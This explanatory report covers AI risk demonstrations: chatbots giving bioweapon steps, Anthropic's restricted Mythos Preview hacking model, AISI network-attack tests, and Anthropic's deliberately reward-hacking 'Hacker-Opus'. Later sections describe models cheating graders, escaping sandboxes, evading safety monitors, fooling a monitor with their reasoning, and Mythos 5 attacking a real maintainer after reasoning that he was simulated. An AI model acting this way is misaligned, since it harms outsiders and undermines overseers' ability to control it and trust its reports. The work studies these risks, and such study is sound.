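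CivAI showed its bioweapons app to a smaller audience. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, from January 2026, describes Hansen opening it on his laptop for a reporter. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to give step-by-step instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax, and would explain any step further at the click of a button. By then CivAI had given about two dozen private demonstrations to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees, though TIME does not name the recipients.

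Hansen had shown another reporter a similar demonstration five months earlier. *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* (Gross, 2025) describes Claude Sonnet 4, then a current model, producing 13 steps for recreating poliovirus. The choice of model matters because TIME's reporter saw an older class of models, and a company can answer a demonstration on older models by pointing to the tighter safeguards on its newer ones.

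TIME's reporter, who is not a biologist, could not tell whether the recipes would work. Hiregowdara said that independent experts in biology and virology had checked the outputs and found the steps "by and large correct". TIME does not name the experts or explain how they checked the outputs, and one wrong step can make mostly correct instructions fail. Hansen told Gross that recreating the virus would still take many difficult steps, including getting laboratory equipment and rare materials.

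A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company does not allow such use of its models, but that it could not verify the demonstration because it was unable to review the research. The spokesperson added that an expert in such weapons needed to assess the prompts and responses. TIME also cites Anthropic's own trials of Claude, in which independent experts assess how much a model could help a novice create a dangerous pathogen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below the company's threshold for danger. This is compatible with CivAI's finding, since a novice might fail even with accurate instructions.

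CivAI could have met Google's objection through coordinated disclosure, by giving the company the transcripts in confidence. TIME does not report whether CivAI offered.

The account of officials' reactions also comes from CivAI. Hiregowdara said senior staff at one congressional office were shocked, because lobbyists for a major AI company had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented such behaviour. TIME does not report any hearing, bill or inquiry that followed.

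In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed-door demonstration in which a research centre of the Department of Homeland Security let members question models without safeguards. Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, reports that the organisers concealed the models' names. In the centre's research, an ordinary model refused a request for an attack plan, while a modified model complied. This comparison showed the effect of removing the safeguards, but not whether the answers were any good. Representative Gabe Evans said that the modified models answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. Few members of Congress, however, could tell whether a fluent answer would work. Members described their alarm to Nickel, who mentions no resulting official action.

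### Harmless stand-in topics

CivAI's public demonstration, *How Far Will AI Go?*, avoids weapons. Visitors choose a topic, such as how to hide an affair with a coworker, and the page generates instructions. CivAI selected topics that are "unethical, but not meaningfully dangerous or illegal". Anyone can try the demonstration, but a would-be attacker learns nothing useful from it.

A model's willingness to give advice about affairs is weak evidence about whether it would help with weapons, because its developer may allow such advice while training it specifically to refuse questions about pathogens. A stand-in is stronger evidence if it tests the same ability or safeguard as the dangerous task. The laboratory study that used harmless proteins in place of toxins did this, because it tested whether redesigned proteins still worked.

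The same page presents CivAI's estimate of the danger, which multiplies the number of people who could carry out a dangerous activity by the share who would:

| Year | People able to do it | Share willing | People able and willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30,000 | 0.001% | 0.3, shown as 0 |
| 2026 | 200,000 | 0.001% | 2 |
| 2028 (forecast) | 1,500,000 | 0.001% | 15 |

Gross reports the same three figures as estimates of how many people could recreate a virus like polio. Neither Gross nor the public page explains how CivAI arrived at them. The calculation also assumes the share of willing people stays constant as the group grows. That share might rise if the newcomers include people who would never have spent years training as biologists, or fall if most of them are students with no wish to hurt anyone.

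### Esvelt's transcripts

Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has tried both a private demonstration and a partly public one. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen capable of causing mass death, and it gave accurate instructions. He put the unassembled biological pieces into test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting on biological risks. The demonstration showed that the materials were obtainable, but because Esvelt was already an expert, it did not show what a novice could do.

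The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations from Esvelt and other scientists. In Esvelt's conversations, Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock industries, and Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin. He withheld others that he considered too dangerous. The newspaper also withheld details. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had tested a chatbot for its maker, asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen in his case, and his confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the chatbot.

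The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. This is a better check than CivAI's because the newspaper named some of its experts. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine their plans. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus, which he compared to a Swiss watch, but he too worried about experienced people.

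Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google's biologists judged the information in its examples to be publicly available. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. She also said the company accepts some unnecessary refusals of biological questions for the sake of caution.

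Out of caution, Esvelt had withheld the conversations that worried him most. This made these replies easier, because the companies were answering a weaker case than the one he believed he had. The selection of conversations could also exaggerate the danger, because The New York Times does not report how many produced nothing alarming. Transcripts also do not measure uplift. The newspaper cites research, including a study that AI companies supported, which found that chatbots help novices learn some laboratory skills but help little with the full range of work needed to make a virus.

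Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. According to Esvelt, Anthropic adjusted Claude to refuse questions about one agricultural threat, although the newspaper tested this protection and found it incomplete. The article does not establish whether the transcripts prompted either change.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to a whole system. On 7 April 2026, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to release the model generally. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million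 in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The company said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it
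- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times
- several flaws in the core of Linux that, in combination, gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine

For many flaws without a fix, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a text. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text, and changing a single letter of the text produces a different string. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can run the formula on them and check that the result matches the earlier hash.

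The method lets Anthropic commit to a finding without helping attackers. If the finding later matches the commitment, this shows that the company did not rewrite it afterwards, but not that the flaw is serious. Anthropic (2026) notes on its public dashboard that the commitment dates come from its own records and may be earlier than the date an entry first appeared there. An outsider therefore needs an old copy of the dashboard to confirm the timing.

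### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic said the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. It did not say how many of these the partners had fixed, though it gave some examples. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

The record is clearer for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. A message on the security site Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's figures from May, which can be compared with those from November:

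| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of flaws without a fix tripled, even though the share with a fix doubled. The November figures cover all the Claude models that Anthropic uses for this work, not only Mythos Preview.

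In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days that its policy allows before publication, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. A few had asked the company to slow down. The 90-day period no longer explains the backlog from May. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those reports would still have had no known fix more than five months later.

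Some of the 967 may not be real flaws. Independent security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check. Maintainers may also have decided that some real flaws were not worth fixing.

### How large the leap was

The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details. He also stated that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws, which is also hard to establish without those details. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes another sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know how much people had helped it.

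Some outsiders, including the AI Security Institute (AISI), had access to Mythos Preview. AISI tested it on two simulated networks and reported that a newer version completed an attack on the first in 6 of 10 attempts and on the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack on the first network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had already described Mythos Preview as a step up over its predecessors, though on small and weakly defended systems.

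The most thorough public review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It distinguishes finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit, a way to use the flaw to make the software do something its owner has not allowed.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit tests into one index and compared the models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the public disagreement arose because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version.

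The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had paid for extensive searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. When Mythos Preview examined the heavily audited code of cURL, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. cURL's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed earlier AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

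Wiblin put the odds at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, after critics called his video about the model too alarmist. Epoch AI's distinction between finding flaws and developing exploits supports a firmer answer. The leap in developing exploits was real, and that ability most justified restricting access. The size of the advance in finding flaws remains uncertain, partly because access was restricted. To measure it, independent testers would need to run Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget. They could publish the number of real flaws each model found without describing any of them.

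### AISI's hardest test network

On 1 December 2026 AISI published a test of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the network with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, followed good security practice and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

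The institute also published the conditions that made the task easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists them: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is strong evidence of capability, but because of these conditions it does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

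The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the purpose of the test and the disabled safeguards, but not the weaknesses that the models exploited. An evaluator has good reasons to withhold these details. Real companies may use software with the same weaknesses, and publication could spoil the test for later models, as with Anthropic's blackmail scene. Readers can understand the main result without them, but to judge how impressive it is, they need to know how much the head start helped.

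AISI's report is easier to trust than Anthropic's announcement because the institute was testing another organisation's products and included a model that failed. The report also led quickly to official advice. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

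An outside tester can check only what a company lets it examine. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a serious weakness in the safeguards of GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version before release, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

### What the delay bought

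Restricting Mythos Preview could protect people only until similar models became available. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations and predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than five months after the first Glasswing announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached, and said the company had strengthened the protections. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading systems in one of AISI's simulated attacks.

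By 2 November, nearly seven months after the announcement, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. A head start helps a volunteer with a long queue of reports much less than it helps a company like Mozilla, which could fix hundreds of flaws in one release. For open-source projects, paying people to repair software would probably have improved safety more than finding further flaws.

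The restriction also let Anthropic decide which defenders got help first. It acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, far more than the roughly 200 organisations in the project. In October it moved to three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

The US government, as well as Anthropic, restricted access to the company's models. After Anthropic released two further models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to suspend all access to them. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that access returned in July, with the government involved.

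### Who gains from alarm

CivAI wants the public to hold AI developers responsible for the harm they cause, and TIME describes CivAI's app as a lobbying tool. Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, wants companies to restrict more biological information to approved users. The New York Times discloses in its article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. All three gain something if readers are alarmed, though that doesn't make their evidence false.

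Anthropic's interests were more mixed. The announcement brought publicity and introduced the model to some of the world's largest technology companies. Once their free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. But Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone else while the restriction lasted, which is some evidence that its concern was sincere.

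Some people in Washington have an interest in raising alarm, but the lobbyists who assured congressional staff that guardrails worked had an interest in keeping them calm. Staff who heard both presentations had no neutral expert in the room and no transcript to send to one. A government laboratory could examine such material in confidence and publish a short assessment of how accurate the instructions were, how many attempts they took, and how much they added to what an internet search would find. Navaie's ladder already provides for this kind of controlled access. The laboratory should also report how many models refused, which TIME's account of the CivAI demonstration omits.

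## Models trained to misbehave for research

Some researchers train bad behaviour into a model, whereas CivAI and Esvelt looked for it in models whose makers had tried to make them safe. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had trained a model, known as Hacker-Opus, on tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other computers to get a better score. The experiment resembles gain-of-function research because the researchers created the hazard they were studying. Hacker-Opus was probably not very dangerous, but the same experiment on a much more capable model could be.

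### Why Anthropic trained it

Companies train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks in practice environments, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. If an environment has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. A reward-seeker is a model that pursues high scores more generally, including in ways that training never rewarded.

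Anthropic had already seen warning signs in its commercial models. In February, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that never mentioned one, and the company discarded three days of training. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

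In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, after an outside partner left the internet connected by mistake. Anthropic suspected that remaining flaws in its training environments were partly to blame. To test this, it trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own environments. In each, either a model had cheated during a real training run or reviewers had found that cheating was possible.

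Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, quotes the company's longer technical post, which calls the result "a plausible proxy" for training without its usual precautions. That description seems generous, because Anthropic picked all 80 environments for their flaws, whereas its April review flagged a little over a tenth of those in use. Hacker-Opus was probably trained on a higher share of flawed environments than a careless company would use by accident.

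Anthropic had studied such models before. Its *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) investigated whether models would tamper with their own rewards. Mowshowitz recounts, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study in which a model that had learned to cheat also tried to sabotage the study's code.

### What the model did

Hacker-Opus could not reach a real computer in these tests. When it issued a command, a second language model wrote the output a real machine might have returned. Anthropic based some of the scenarios on two events in July, AISI's hacking exercise and the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face.

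In the simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack systems belonging to the company and to outsiders. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. Anthropic does not report in its summary whether an expert checked that advice, so it is evidence that the model was willing to help, but not that its help would make building a weapon easier.

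Anthropic ran the same hacking simulations on the model before its extra training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. This comparison is the best part of the experiment because it links the change to the training rather than to the wording of the scenarios.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic has some alignment problems* gives some of the rates from the technical post. Hacker-Opus cheated more often when a task was impossible, with the rate rising from 37% to 97%. It behaved normally when it saw no sign of a grader, and its score in an automated alignment audit improved slightly, from 4.34 to 4.20 (lower is better). It did not seem to seek reward beyond the task. When it reviewed its own cheating from the outside, it correctly labelled it as cheating, even when it could award the points.

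The journalist Kelsey Piper said she had at first found the model's normal behaviour in chats reassuring, but wondered whether stray text on the internet might trigger its harmful behaviour. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that she should not be reassured at all. In his view, a model that would carry out nearly every step of the Hugging Face attack is more worrying if it looks normal the rest of the time. He is right about testing before release, because a model like this one could pass an audit that never suggests it is being scored.

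The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such attacks, but it does not show that flawed training produced the attacks of that summer. In a later assessment of the incidents in its partner's tests, Anthropic found no single root cause for Claude Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet. The tendency had not become more common during reinforcement learning. Cheating in training may still have contributed to the other fault Anthropic identified, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task.

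It is unclear whether Hacker-Opus took the simulations seriously. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz thought its behaviour looked "incredibly like roleplay", though he expected role-play to do the same damage as the real thing. The July incidents support that expectation. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

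### How the press told it

According to Tangermann's headline and the line below it, the model "did some REALLY bad things" and "did not enjoy being contained". Readers had to continue to the article itself to learn that the attacks were simulated. Tangermann also explains there that Anthropic misaligned the model on purpose.

Tangermann's article is less accurate about motives. It says that the company was testing "how bad an AI model could really get" and that the model "happily obliged" when a researcher asked about weapons. According to Anthropic's summary, the company was testing one explanation for the July incidents, and the model gave such advice to satisfy a grader. A model that helps anyone who asks needs different safeguards from one that misbehaves to raise its score. The model broke out of its sandbox because the answers were outside, and nothing in Anthropic's summary suggests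 that it disliked the sandbox.

*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) covered the same announcement but led with the pause in training and what Claude had done to real systems. That was arguably the more important news, since real organisations had been affected, but it is easier to write a headline about a model that a company made evil on purpose.

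### What Anthropic published and what it kept

Anthropic published the summary and the technical post. The summary does not mention releasing the model, the 80 environments or the full test records. Keeping the environments private is easy to defend, because they are working training material and make up most of what someone would need to train a similar model. But it also means that outsiders cannot check the rates.

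Researchers have been more open with some earlier models. The index of Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an open-source replication of a misaligned model the company built for an auditing exercise. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* came with its training dataset, even though models trained on it sometimes produced text about subjugating humanity.

Outsiders can also test the general idea without Anthropic's materials. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit the flaws in four purpose-built environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found part of the wider misbehaviour outside a company's own training system. These studies make Anthropic's main finding more credible and show that withholding one company's materials does not keep others from building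 similar models.

The field has no settled view of how freely to share knowledge about building misaligned models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which an AI system is helping researchers build such models and has ideas for making them more effective. In the answer key, sharing the ideas openly is the aligned choice and withholding the most dangerous ones is misaligned. The researchers rightly list the question among their ambiguous examples, since a careful human scientist might well withhold something.

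### The comparison with gain-of-function research

The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* asked whether researchers should build dangerous abilities into AI systems to test their defences, and what precautions they would need. One person replied that all technology is gain-of-function research on matter, and that "what matters is how dangerous the gained function is".

By that standard, Hacker-Opus doesn't fit well. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's viruses gained the ability to spread through the air, whereas Anthropic reports a change in what its model was willing to do, not in what it could do. Training a model to find unknown software flaws would be a closer match, and companies do that as part of ordinary product development. The comparison still has some merit, but each part of it needs to be considered separately.

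**The researcher creates the hazard.** This is plainly true of Hacker-Opus, and it puts more weight on containment. In Bouke's formula, training a model to misbehave raises the chance that it tries to overstep, so its surroundings have to stop it more reliably. Suppose that a sandbox fails once in every 10,000 attempts to escape, and that researchers run a model 5,000 times:

| Model | Share of runs with an escape attempt | Expected escapes in 5,000 runs |
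|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 0.005 |
| Deliberately misaligned | 90% | 0.45 |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a sandbox that is good enough for an ordinary model may not be for one trained to misbehave. Anthropic avoided most of the problem by simulating the tools, which left the model almost nothing to escape into. That solution would work less well for a more capable model, which would be better at noticing that its tools were fake. Researchers would then learn less from its behaviour and be tempted to give it real tools. It would also be better at finding holes in a real sandbox. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox in 2026 through a previously unknown flaw.

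A leaked copy of a misaligned model can't be recalled, but the possibility of a leak adds little to the danger of theft that Anthropic already faces. A thief who could reach Hacker-Opus could presumably also reach the company's ordinary models, which would be more valuable to steal. Someone who wants an agent for crime needs it to follow orders, and a model that games whatever scores it does so unreliably. The added danger would be greater if the model could copy itself out without a thief.

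**Published recipes make it easier for others to train misbehaving models.** The comparison with the bird flu papers is weak on this point. The fear about Fouchier's paper was that it would show someone who wanted a pandemic virus how to make one. Few people want a reward-seeker, and a company can get one by neglecting its quality checks. ChaosGPT's maker obtained an agent with a destructive goal without training a model. Other developers have the most to gain from Anthropic's account, because they can check their own environments for the same faults.

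Publication may have a slower effect, however, because code and text on the internet can end up in the training data of later models, as the forum post points out. The subtitle of *Alignment Pretraining* is "AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment". If that is right, detailed stories about misbehaving models could encourage the behaviour they describe, a risk with no close equivalent in virology. Developers can reduce this risk by filtering such text out of the training data, which is much easier than vaccinating a population.

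**The model may be no more capable than those on sale.** This is a good argument for Hacker-Opus, because Anthropic sells models of the Opus class, but it is incomplete because the versions on sale have safeguards that a research model may lack. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic attributed some of Hacker-Opus's compliance with harmful requests to a lack of training against jailbreaks, and he was not persuaded that this training would have been enough. The argument would fail entirely if a company trained a model stronger than any on the market to misbehave. Companies have the opportunity to do this because they routinely test such models before release.

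**The model does not spread by itself.** An escaped virus can multiply in its hosts without help. Hacker-Opus needs expensive computers and someone to run it, and it showed no sign of pursuing anything beyond its current task. This is the biggest difference between the two kinds of research, and the one that depends most on the model's abilities.

Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face over several days. Mowshowitz argues from this case that agents can combine in larger and more dangerous projects even when each cares only about its own current reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a smaller risk from present systems. It considers reward-seekers easier to defend against than a model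 with a lasting plan to take control, because separate copies of a reward-seeker generally do not share a goal. But it expects "wildly superhuman" versions to pose an enormous risk of loss of control.

The best reason to train models to misbehave for research is that companies are already building systems that could develop harmful goals without anyone intending it. The "No Blue Sky" principle limited American flu research funding to viruses that could also arise naturally. A similar test for AI would be whether ordinary training could produce the harmful goal by accident.

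Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied models that believed their grader and their developers wanted different things. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the tendency to side with the grader rose over a real training run and predicts that it will keep growing. Anthropic has also found harmful behaviour in its ordinary models. In a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models engaged in such behaviour in about 30% of cases.

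A model trained to enjoy cruelty would fail the same test. No company's training seems likely to produce such a model by accident, so studying one would protect very few people, and the laboratory that built it would become the main place from which one could escape.

Greater capability strengthens this last argument, but it also makes the experiment more dangerous and its results harder to interpret. As *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment* points out, a biologist can compare a laboratory animal with the creature it stands in for, but nobody has seen the future models that Hacker-Opus is meant to represent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a section on the difficulty of producing "coherently or subtly misaligned research models". If the most worrying kind of misalignment is also the hardest to produce on purpose, experiments like this one may mostly teach researchers about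 cruder kinds.

### Rules for containing these models

The closest thing to a published containment rule is a set of practices that Anthropic issued in August 2026. It wrote them for outside organisations that run hacking tests on unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and it says that it follows them internally as well. They require testers to:

- run the model in a hardened sandbox, by default with no internet access, and verify the set-up before every evaluation
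- let the model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox
- confirm that the task has a solution, since agents look for other routes when it has none
- state in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if it goes out of bounds

Most of these practices would suit a deliberately misaligned model, but they do not mention such models, and two of them assume some good faith from the model. In the escape trial, testers tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. A model trained to cheat might do neither. Monitoring the model's reasoning has a similar weakness. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the attack because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. For a model like Hacker-Opus, testers should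 rely on the second sandbox and on records of what the model did, and treat the model's own account only as supplementary evidence.

Anthropic is also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than these. The nearest proposal on releasing a misaligned model is Navaie's disclosure ladder, which could limit the model files to vetted researchers.

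### Who reviews the work before it starts

In its summary, Anthropic does not identify a person or committee that approved the Hacker-Opus experiment in advance. The company had just paused its riskier training environments until it could review them, so it may well have an internal approval procedure, but any internal reviewer would work for the organisation that wants the result.

The outside bodies that review other kinds of research have little authority over this kind. University ethics boards mainly protect human participants, and an experiment in which a model attacks imaginary computers has none. Funders can attach conditions to grants, but Anthropic itself paid for the experiment. The American pathogen policy covers only life sciences research.

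*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing the risks, safeguards and safer alternatives before biological research that uses AI begins, and continuing to review them afterwards. The same assessment would make sense for misaligned models. For Hacker-Opus, a reviewer could have asked whether the team could answer its question with a smaller model, whether any tool needed to be real, who could copy the model, and when the company would delete it. The answers would probably have been acceptable. A short internal check seems enough for a model that is weaker than those on sale and has only simulated tools. Outside review is worth the delay once a team wants to misalign a model stronger than the public ones, or to connect a misaligned model to real systems.

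So far, outsiders have mostly reviewed this work after it was done. For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. METR has since obtained much wider access for its investigation of the hacking incidents, including confidential interviews with staff. Reviewers with similar access could examine a plan for another model like Hacker-Opus before anyone trained it, when they could still ask for a safer design.

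## Test results reported as agents "going rogue"

Anthropic trained Hacker-Opus to help explain real, unplanned attacks by agents. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed one such attack, from its July hacking exercise. Three months earlier, Emergence AI had reported that agents in a simulated town committed hundreds of crimes. The press covered both as AI turning bad, but only AISI's agents are known to have affected anyone outside the test.

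### AISI's hacking exercise

AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks. It ran seven models on them a total of 122 times, each time asking the agent to find a protected piece of data in the network. It allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted an unrelated open-source project, which it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. The agent had proposed malicious code to the project, used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, and sent harmful files to real people. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

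Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44. If the runs were independent, nine in 43 would suggest a true rate of between 11% and 35%. But one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them, so some runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one had.

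AISI found no real-world harm, but people outside the test were affected. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. According to the technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), a suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

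The institute had seen a few events under very specific conditions, so it could not say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. It had no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The evidence about the agent's beliefs was mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

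### Replaying the attack

On 23 October AISI (2026) published an investigation into how the model's own failings had contributed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake about the maintainer.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of past steps with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. In separate runs, they asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

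With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, although the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be hurt.

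Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks, but lacked the training records that could confirm it. They also had to rely on the model's own words, which may not reflect what caused its actions.

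To find out how widespread the behaviour was, they ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, between two and five times each:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
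| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Every scenario behind the 60% figure was a hacking challenge that began with a summary of failed attempts, which put the model under pressure to try something else, so the figure is not an estimate of what Mythos 5 does in ordinary work.

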